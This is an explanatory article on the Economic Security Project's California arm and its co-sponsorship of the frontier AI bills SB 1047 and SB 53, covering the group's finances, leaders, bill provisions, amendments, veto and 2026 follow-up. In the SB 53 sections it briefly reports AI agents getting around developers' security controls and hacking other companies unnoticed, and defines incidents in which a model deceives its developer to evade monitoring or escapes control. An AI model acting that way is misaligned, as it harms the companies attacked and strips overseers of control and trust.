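# The Economic Security Project and California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

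## The organisation, its leaders and its California arm

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against the power of very large companies and for guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments that people can spend as they choose. Natalie Foster, Chris Hughes and Dorian Warren founded it in 2016. Its California advocacy arm, Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), co-sponsored two bills on the most powerful AI models: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025.

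In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and works for its passage, often by supplying the idea, helping with the drafting and finding witnesses for hearings. In the US Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill. Californians call that legislator the author, who also carries the bill through the committees and decides which amendments to accept. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both AI bills. Because a sponsor has no vote and doesn't control amendments, sponsorship is good evidence that a group worked on a bill but fairly weak evidence that it shaped any particular clause. Several groups can sponsor the same bill, and the state's records sometimes call them "sources". That is why the *Economic Security Project Action* entry in the news outlet CalMatters' database of California politics includes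 the label "Economic Security California Action (co-source)".

The terms "frontier model" and "compute" recur in both bills. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute is the specialised hardware and data centre capacity that developers need to train and run such models. Both bills proposed safety duties for frontier developers and a publicly owned computing cluster, CalCompute. CalCompute was much closer to ESP's earlier work than the safety duties were.

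### From cash payments to public options

ESP became known for its work in Stockton, a city in California's Central Valley. According to Economic Security Project Action, the group's lobbying body, that work began in 2017, when Mayor Michael Tubbs announced a guaranteed income trial at an ESP conference, with ESP's backing. The trial paid 125 residents $500 a month. The group says two later bills in Congress adopted ESP's proposal for a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. Then-Senator Kamala Harris introduced one in 2018 and Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced the other in 2019, but neither became law.

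The Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* reports 130 pilots and 40,000 recipients since then, with more than 30 of the pilots and 10,000 of the recipients in California. These are the group's own figures, and ESP writes only that its "efforts have expanded to" those pilots, which leaves open how many it paid for and how many it merely encouraged. *California Partners With Philanthropy to Boost Guaranteed Income Pilot Program* (2022), from the Office of the Governor of California, provides at least some outside confirmation that the state took the group seriously. It lists ESP as one of four organisations with members on the council that would review applications to a philanthropic fund for state-backed pilots.

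The larger sums come through tax credits. Economic Security California (2026), the name ESP uses for its charitable work in the state, values three California credits at more than $1.4 billion a year. The group calls its work "central" to them and says it helped triple one, create another and open both to people who file taxes without a Social Security number. ESP was never the only group asking for those changes. When Economic Security Project Action (2022) endorsed a later bill for cash payments and bigger credits, it named other supporters, including United Ways of California and Golden State Opportunity. It is hard to tell from outside how much any one group mattered.

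In May 2019 Hughes, who had helped to start Facebook, called in the *New York Times* for the government to break the company up, and campaigning against corporate concentration became the second half of ESP's programme. Both halves concern the cost of living. ESP argues that concentrated corporate power has made groceries, care and prescription drugs "punishingly expensive", and a cash payment does little for a family if higher prices absorb it. The group helped to set up the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of organisations that work together against corporate concentration.

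The Economic Security Project (ESP) described public options as the next phase of its antimonopoly work in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. A public option is a good or service that government provides alongside private suppliers, which can address market concentration without breaking up companies. ESP's examples included Direct File, a free federal service for filing tax returns, and publicly run grocery stores in Illinois.

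ESP's model for California is CalRx, a state programme that supplies medicines at low prices. The group describes it as California "manufacturing affordable life-saving medications", though the state contracts with outside manufacturers and puts its own label on the product. ESP claims only to "amplify" the programme, not to have created it. CalRx helps explain the reasoning behind CalCompute. Where a few firms control something that many people need, the state can become a supplier, giving the private firms a competitor that does not have to maximise its profit. In the same tax return, ESP reported holding a series of conversations with experts on AI during 2024, which it listed under its work on markets, along with groceries and childcare.

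AI is one of many issues the group works on. CalMatters has recorded the group's positions on 30 California bills, including bills on surveillance pricing, unemployment insurance, corporate tax and loan interest rates.

### Two corporations and several names

The group uses at least four names, and some documents use a fifth, "Economic Security Action California", for ESCAA. The names appear to refer to just two legal entities.

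The first is ESP itself, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, ESP may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. Its lobbying limit for 2024, calculated from its spending, was $657,872, and it reported lobbying costs of $188.

The second body, Economic Security Project Action (ESP Action), does the lobbying. It is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), so gifts to it are not tax-deductible, but it may lobby without a comparable cap and spend money on elections as long as politics is not its main activity. ESP Action's *Lobbying Registration* with Congress, effective from November 2020, lists tax credits for workers and families as a lobbying issue. In October 2024 it reported spending $107,746 on elections independently of any candidate's campaign, according to the 2024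 page of ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*.

ESCAA seems to be the name ESP Action uses in California, and Economic Security California seems to be the name ESP uses there. The Economic Security Project (2024) announced Economic Security California as its new "state affiliate" on 30 January 2024, about a week before Wiener introduced SB 1047. But on its tax return for that year, ESP answered "no" when asked whether it had local chapters, branches or affiliates, and it listed ESP Action as its only related organisation. ESCAA's web page, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* (Economic Security Project Action), is on ESP Action's site. This evidence doesn't quite rule out a separate California corporation, but the simplest reading is that ESCAA has no budget, board or staff apart from ESP Action's.

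ESP and ESP Action are hard to distinguish. All five of ESP's directors also sit on ESP Action's seven-member board, and the two staff lists are nearly identical. In 2024 they shared employees at a cost of $1.46 million, and ESP Action gave ESP a further $477,279. Teri Olle, who led the California work, earned about $179,000 that year from the two organisations combined. They reported her pay inconsistently, with each claiming to have paid the larger share.

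ESP dates itself from 2016 but incorporated only on 5 November 2020. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*, a critical profile on a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, says that the Hopewell Fund, a charity that houses other people's projects, ran ESP. That could explain the gap. The profile also describes ESP Action as a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal lobbying nonprofit. This claim is harder to accept because ESP Action has filed tax returns in its own name since 2018.

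### Budget and funders

ESP took in $14.6 million in 2024 and spent $10.2 million. The year before, it took in and spent $11.2 million. It employed 37 people during 2024 and made about $1.7 million in grants, the largest of which was $222,000 to Vanderbilt University. ESP Action is smaller, but its spending more than doubled from $1.7 million in 2023 to $3.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*, which collects its returns. The returns do not show whether the increase was connected to SB 1047, the group's main AI campaign that year, because they have no separate line for AI. 2024 was also an election year, and the group was campaigning on taxes in several states.

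Almost all of this money came from donations. ESP withheld its donors' names from the public copy of its return, as the law allows, so the filing does not show whether Hughes helped fund the organisation he chairs, or whether any of the foundations that fund AI safety work contributed. One funder has disclosed its own support. The Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* describes two grants unrelated to AI, one for a conference on what should replace free-market economic policy and one for Next River, a smaller project that ESP houses.

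### The people

Natalie Foster came to ESP from online political organising. According to the Aspen Institute, where she has been a senior fellow working on the future of work, she was deputy organising director of MoveOn.org, founded the Sierra Club's first digital department, and was digital director for the Democratic National Committee and Organizing for America, Barack Obama's grassroots operation. She then co-founded Rebuild the Dream, a platform for economic campaigns, with the activist Van Jones and was its chief executive, according to the Milken Institute's *Natalie Foster*. Her book on guaranteed income and related policies, *The Guarantee*, was published in April 2024, during the SB 1047 campaign.

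Chris Hughes is the best known of the founders. He helped start Facebook as a student at Harvard, left in 2007 and worked as a volunteer on Obama's first presidential campaign. In 2012 he bought a majority stake in *The New Republic*, a political magazine, which he sold in 2016, the year ESP began. He has since written *Fair Shot* (2018), on inequality, and *Marketcrafters* (2025), a history of how American governments have shaped markets. The third founder, Dorian Warren, is a political scientist who has led Community Change, a national organising group. He and Foster began as co-presidents of ESP Action, and she was sole president from 2020.

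Teri Olle (Teresa in the filings) is the leader most relevant to the two bills. By 2020 she was ESP Action's California campaign director and one of the three lobbyists it registered with Congress that year, for work on tax credits. She became director of Economic Security California and held that post through the SB 1047 campaign. She therefore came to AI policy through the group's work on getting money to poor families, a different route from that of most advocates of frontier model rules.

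Taylor Jo Isenberg has run the staff as executive director since 2020, after a year as co-director of ESP Action. For most of that time ESP also had a president. Its 2024 return names Foster in that role. Her pay from the two bodies that year was about $299,000, close to the $309,000 of the year before, so she probably served for all or nearly all of 2024. By July 2025 the Economic Security Project's team page listed Foster only as a board member and co-founder, and showed no president among the staff. She most likely stepped down in the first half of 2025. Isenberg signed the 2024 return in October 2025, which at least partly explains why sources from that year appear to conflict. Foster was therefore president when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but an ordinary director by the time he signed SB 53.

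As of August 2026, Hughes chaired the Economic Security Project's board, and Foster and Warren were members. The other two directors were Felicia Wong, the treasurer, and Aisha Nyandoro, who runs a guaranteed income programme for mothers in Jackson, Mississippi. Isenberg remained executive director.

Olle had meanwhile been promoted to vice president of states strategy, a title that covers more than California. In January 2026 she was still speaking as director of Economic Security California in her response to the governor's budget (Economic Security California, 2026). By August, ESCAA's page listed her at the head of its California team, above Mónica V. Lazo, the California campaigns director, and Mona Masri, the California director of strategic initiatives. The page listed Sarah Saheb as director for Illinois, the other state where ESP has a permanent operation, but listed no equivalent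 post for California. This suggests that Olle was still directing the California work, with Lazo and Masri handling more of it from day to day.

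## SB 1047 in 2024: sponsorship, passage and veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024 and announced it the next day. Most of the argument about the bill over the following seven months concerned its safety rules, but Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) first presented it as a bill about public computing. Its launch release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), opened with CalCompute and turned to safety testing only at the end of the first paragraph. In two statements in the release, Teri Olle discussed the few companies that dominate AI and the cost of the computing power needed to compete with them, but did not mention catastrophic harm.

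### CalCompute as first proposed

The early version of the bill would have required the state's Department of Technology to create CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing on 2 April, describes a cloud platform that the state would own and host, with staff to run it and help people use it. The department would hire consultants to survey existing cloud companies and their prices, decide how to choose projects, and work out how the state might use its computing capacity in an emergency. Wiener said CalCompute would serve start-ups, researchers and community groups.

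Money for CalCompute could come from the state budget, local funds or private donations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, objected to the donations because they would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, which might then gain influence over the project. CalCompute otherwise caused little controversy. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, commended the project.

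It is unclear who first proposed CalCompute. The idea fits ESP's interest in public options, but both ESCAA and Wiener promoted it from the first day. Senator Steve Padilla also wanted California to support AI research directly, and proposed a state AI research hub in a separate bill that year.

### What the bill required

The safety rules applied only to "covered models". In the final text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Wiener estimated that the largest models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) could change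 the computing thresholds, but not the cost thresholds.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut down both the training run and any copies under its control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. It would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the full one to the Attorney General on request.

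After training the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of any of these harms, the bill banned releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

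Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, who could have sued those that broke the law. The bill also protected employees who reported violations, and it required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency, would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

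### The sponsors and their allies

The Senate analysis lists ESCAA, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice as the bill's co-sponsors. Their letters to the committee show what each contributed to the campaign.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued for the bill on the grounds of catastrophic risk. In 2023 it had organised a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, who both later endorsed SB 1047. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, mobilised young activists and went through the bill's safeguards one by one, arguing that they would not burden smaller companies.

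In its letter, ESCAA focused on market power, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models and could favour the businesses they owned. As a remedy, it defended the bill's requirement that frontier developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully between customers. This provision drew much less attention than the safety rules.

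Most of the early supporters were AI safety organisations and small technology companies. The main labour supporters were the District Council of Iron Workers, on the April list, and SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union, on the June list. Indivisible CA StateStrong, a progressive activist network, was on both lists, and the Latino Community Foundation had joined by June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, two digital rights groups, offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. By the end, the coalition also included people from Hollywood and women's groups, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

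SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation look more like ESCAA's usual allies than the Center for AI Safety's, so ESCAA may have helped recruit them, though no public record confirms it. Legislative records show that ESCAA sponsored the bill and argued for the pricing rule, and its own releases show that it campaigned publicly from launch to veto. There is less evidence that it helped draft the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), attributes the explanation of one exemption to "the author and sponsors", without distinguishing among the three sponsors. It includes arguments from the other two sponsors but none from ESCAA.

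Both committees named Economic Security Project Action as the sponsor in their lists of supporters, while ESCAA calls itself an "affiliate" of that organization in its releases.

### Objections and amendments

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of trade associations against the bill. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Among academics, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had founded an AI start-up, argued that it would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported.

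Early versions of the bill excused a developer from most duties if it could rule out dangerous abilities before training a model. CalChamber called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The Senate committee's staff replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out those abilities, and could still train the model under safeguards if they couldn't. In June the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption. This fixed the logical problem but made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to follow the rules.

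Anyone can run and alter a model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. CalChamber argued that developers could not build a shutdown switch into such an open model. The committee therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, and its staff wrote that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

That left open who was responsible for altered copies. Under the June version, the original developer had to guard against dangerous changes to its model until someone else's fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could do this. They cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), could begin to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly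 unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee responded by letting regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

CalChamber wanted the person who intended the harm to be liable. Wiener kept the developer's responsibility but narrowed it. The final bill required "reasonable care", a less demanding standard than the "reasonable assurance" required in the June version. It excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, as well as harms that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. A developer releasing an open model still had to consider how others might modify it.

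Critics also said that the bill would hurt start-ups. The Chamber of Progress argued that it would entrench the largest companies, the same outcome that ESCAA hoped to prevent. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties, because they spent far less than $100 million on training a model. He was right about direct costs. But if the rules discouraged large developers from publishing their weights, start-ups that build on free models would be hurt even if their own spending fell below the threshold.

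Olle responded on 28 June, between the bill's first two Assembly committee votes, in a statement published by Economic Security Project Action (2024). She accused "Big Tech companies and their wealthy investors" of using monopoly power and large budgets to sway lawmakers, and of spreading "misinformation, scare tactics, and blatant falsehoods". She also argued that the history of the internet and social media showed that the industry would not regulate itself. She gave no examples and did not discuss start-ups, open models or liability. Wiener and the committee staff gave opponents the detailed answers. Olle's distrust of self-regulation was a reasonable argument for having some law, but not evidence that this bill put responsibility in the right place. The opponents included not only large technology companies but also the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small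 firms.

The Legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August. The later amendments narrowed liability and replaced a proposed state division of AI regulators with a smaller role for GovOps and its board. They also moved the start of mandatory audits up from 2028 to 2026, but dropped the requirement that developers get an auditor's certificate before release.

The Legislature probably removed the pricing rule, one of ESCAA's priorities, since it does not appear in the official digest of the final bill. CalCompute, another ESCAA priority, remained in a much weaker form. The final bill called for a consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report by January 2026, rather than requiring a department to create it. The consortium would be set up only if a later budget funded it.

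ESCAA continued to describe CalCompute as if the bill would build it. On 28 August, its *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) called CalCompute "a new public cloud computing infrastructure" and a "public option for AI development", which overstated what the Assembly had just passed. The headline was now about safety, whereas February's had been about the public cloud.

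### Passage and veto

The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the result the same day and again promoted CalCompute for researchers and start-ups without "hundreds of millions to invest". Opposition grew in the Assembly, whose committees approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in July and 11 to 3 in August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

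The full Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 on 28 August (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024). Seven Democrats voted against it, and about a fifth of the members did not vote. On 29 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9, sending the bill to Newsom. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

Before deciding on the bill, Newsom told a technology conference in September that it could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. The article also reported opposition from several Democrats in Congress. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

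In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. CalChamber's coalition had made a similar argument in April, calling the definition of a covered model both too broad and too narrow.

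Newsom was right that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Wiener defended using it by arguing that more computing generally produces more capable models, and that nobody can rule out dangerous abilities in an unusually large model without testing it. Newsom's approach of judging a system by where it is used works well for something like software that screens job applicants, but less well for a general-purpose model that can help one person with homework and another with a weapon. He did not explain how his approach would handle such a model.

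Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do, and announced that Li and other experts would help develop them. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

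CalChamber thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle called the veto proof of the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom's main objection matched one that the trade associations had raised, so industry pressure may well have mattered, but he could also have found the argument persuasive on its merits. Olle offered no evidence about how he reached his decision. She also said 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, but didn't name the poll.

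Olle regretted losing both the safety rules and the chance to widen access to AI, and said that ESCAA would continue to work for AI that served the public. Newsom's veto message did not mention the CalCompute cluster.

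## SB 53 from 2025 to 2026: the law and its unfunded computing cluster

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. The February draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept only two parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and protection for employees who report dangers. Newsom had not objected to either part. Wiener added duties for AI developers only after the governor's experts published their report.

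### From the working group to the bill

Newsom chose three people to lead the expert group: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill, but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage the risks of their models and outsiders check what they disclose.

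Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on more evidence. The group argued that evidence includes simulations, modelling and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. It also argued that early laws should produce more evidence. Developers know the most about their own models, so the group recommended that they publish more about them. It also recommended whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

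By July, SB 53 required large developers to publish safety protocols, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "light-touch approach" because developers had to explain how they handled catastrophic risks but could decide how to handle them.

The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, but probably before Wiener added these duties, so that vote is weak evidence of support for them. Two Assembly committees then approved it with no votes against, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it in August with every Democrat in favour and the Republicans not voting, according to Economic Security California Action's *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (2025). The full Legislature passed it in September. Newsom signed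 it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Sponsors and supporters

ESCAA and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety and security policy, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

ESCAA made its public case mostly in press statements. In Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), Teri Olle accused "tech titans" of "fearmongering" about the effect of oversight on innovation. The release again put CalCompute ahead of the safety rules, which it described as making existing voluntary commitments compulsory. That description was fair, and the rules' overlap with existing commitments helps explain why SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047.

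The privacy committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists 56 supporters, though three of the entries are Encode under different names. The list includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and the University of California, the intended home of CalCompute. Oakland Privacy, which had supported SB 1047 only conditionally, backed SB 53 outright.

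Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list, and the committee printed its letter as the sole argument in support. The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required, but that without a law they might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. That argument may be right, but Anthropic also had an interest in making it, because the law would require little new work from the company and would bind its rivals to similar practices.

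### What the law requires

The enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

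Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have either given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

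Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In it, the company must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

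The law lists the topics a company's safety framework must cover but sets no standards for them. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises little has few commitments it can be penalised for breaking. Publication is the main check on this, because anyone can compare companies' promises. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* points out that the EU's AI Act also requires companies to disclose safety plans, but only privately to a government agency.

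Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

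A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

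Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

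Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches of the safety rules. The penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no penalty under that clause if they don't.

### What the Legislature cut

Many of these provisions were stronger in the summer of 2025. The two committee analyses and the enacted text show the main changes:

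| Provision | Summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
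| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to OES |
| Loss of control is reportable if it causes | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or injury |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law broader. Losing the audits mattered most, because they were the bill's main way of checking companies' claims about themselves. The privacy committee had added them in July, with a start date of 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Cutting contractors from the whistleblower rules further weakened outside checks, since auditors and the external testers who try to make models misbehave are often contractors. The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

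The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both trade associations, still opposed the bill after the cuts. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet welcomed the amendments but remained opposed unless Wiener made more. In a joint letter, they argued that the rules should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. They wanted the law to say that developers weren't responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

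The complaint about fines was overstated, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on severity. The associations had a stronger case about company size. The governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, and SB 53 doesn't require a well-funded start-up with a frontier model but little revenue to publish a safety framework.

### The law in its first year

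SB 53 took effect in 2026 and was still in force that December. It is too early to judge its enforcement. The first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, from OES and the Attorney General, aren't due until 2027. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, reviews the state's record on AI at some length but mentions no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53.

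The order responded to AI agents that had got around their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. SB 53 covers such behaviour poorly. If an agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, its developer generally has to report it only if the incident does catastrophic damage or the agent deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2025 version of the bill also included loss of control that caused financial damage, so it would probably have covered more of these cases.

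Newsom asked GovOps to consider a wider definition of incidents, on-site evaluators at large developers, independent checks of their safety documents and a "kill switch" for frontier models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two laws he had just signed. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

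GovOps completed its paper, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, the paper recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent verification throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed another proposal, to count companies that spend heavily on AI research as large developers, whatever their revenue. That would close the gap the trade associations had pointed out.

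Most of these proposals need legislation. Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on it with the Legislature in January 2027, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also praised the paper.

Federal law could still displace SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. GovTech reported that when the working group published its report in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's spending package. Congress dropped the moratorium. In March 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki, the White House published a national AI framework that identified "onerous" state laws for possible pre-emption.

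On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the Economic Security Project (ESP) argued in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) that a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation would let the industry "act with impunity". ESP was defending a state's freedom to regulate when the federal government does not, and did not say whether it would accept a strong federal law in place of state ones.

Technology companies often object that they would have to follow different rules in different states. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before there was "consensus in Washington". The concern had some basis. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and carried penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

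SB 53 reduces the problem by overriding new local rules on catastrophic risk within California and by letting OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is roughly as strict or stricter. It also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Singer was also a lead writer of the working group's report, so he was describing the influence of an approach he had helped design. The patchwork objection weakens as states copy one another more closely, though even small differences in deadlines and definitions add legal work.

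### CalCompute without a budget

When Newsom signed SB 53, ESCAA and ESP celebrated CalCompute as if the state had agreed to build it. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle said that "the creation of a public option for computing power" would widen access to AI infrastructure. She went further in ESP's release, saying "we have an investment in the computing power". The state had not invested anything, and the law only provides for a consortium to design the cluster if the Legislature appropriates money for it. Neither release mentioned this condition, which was also in SB 1047.

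The statute's consortium has 14 unpaid members. The head of GovOps appoints eight, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. By 1 January 2027 GovOps would send the Legislature the consortium's report, covering existing computing resources, CalCompute's cost and possible funding, and recommendations on who should run it and who could use it. The consortium would have to try to place the cluster within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it, a funding source the Future of Life Institute had opposed in 2024.

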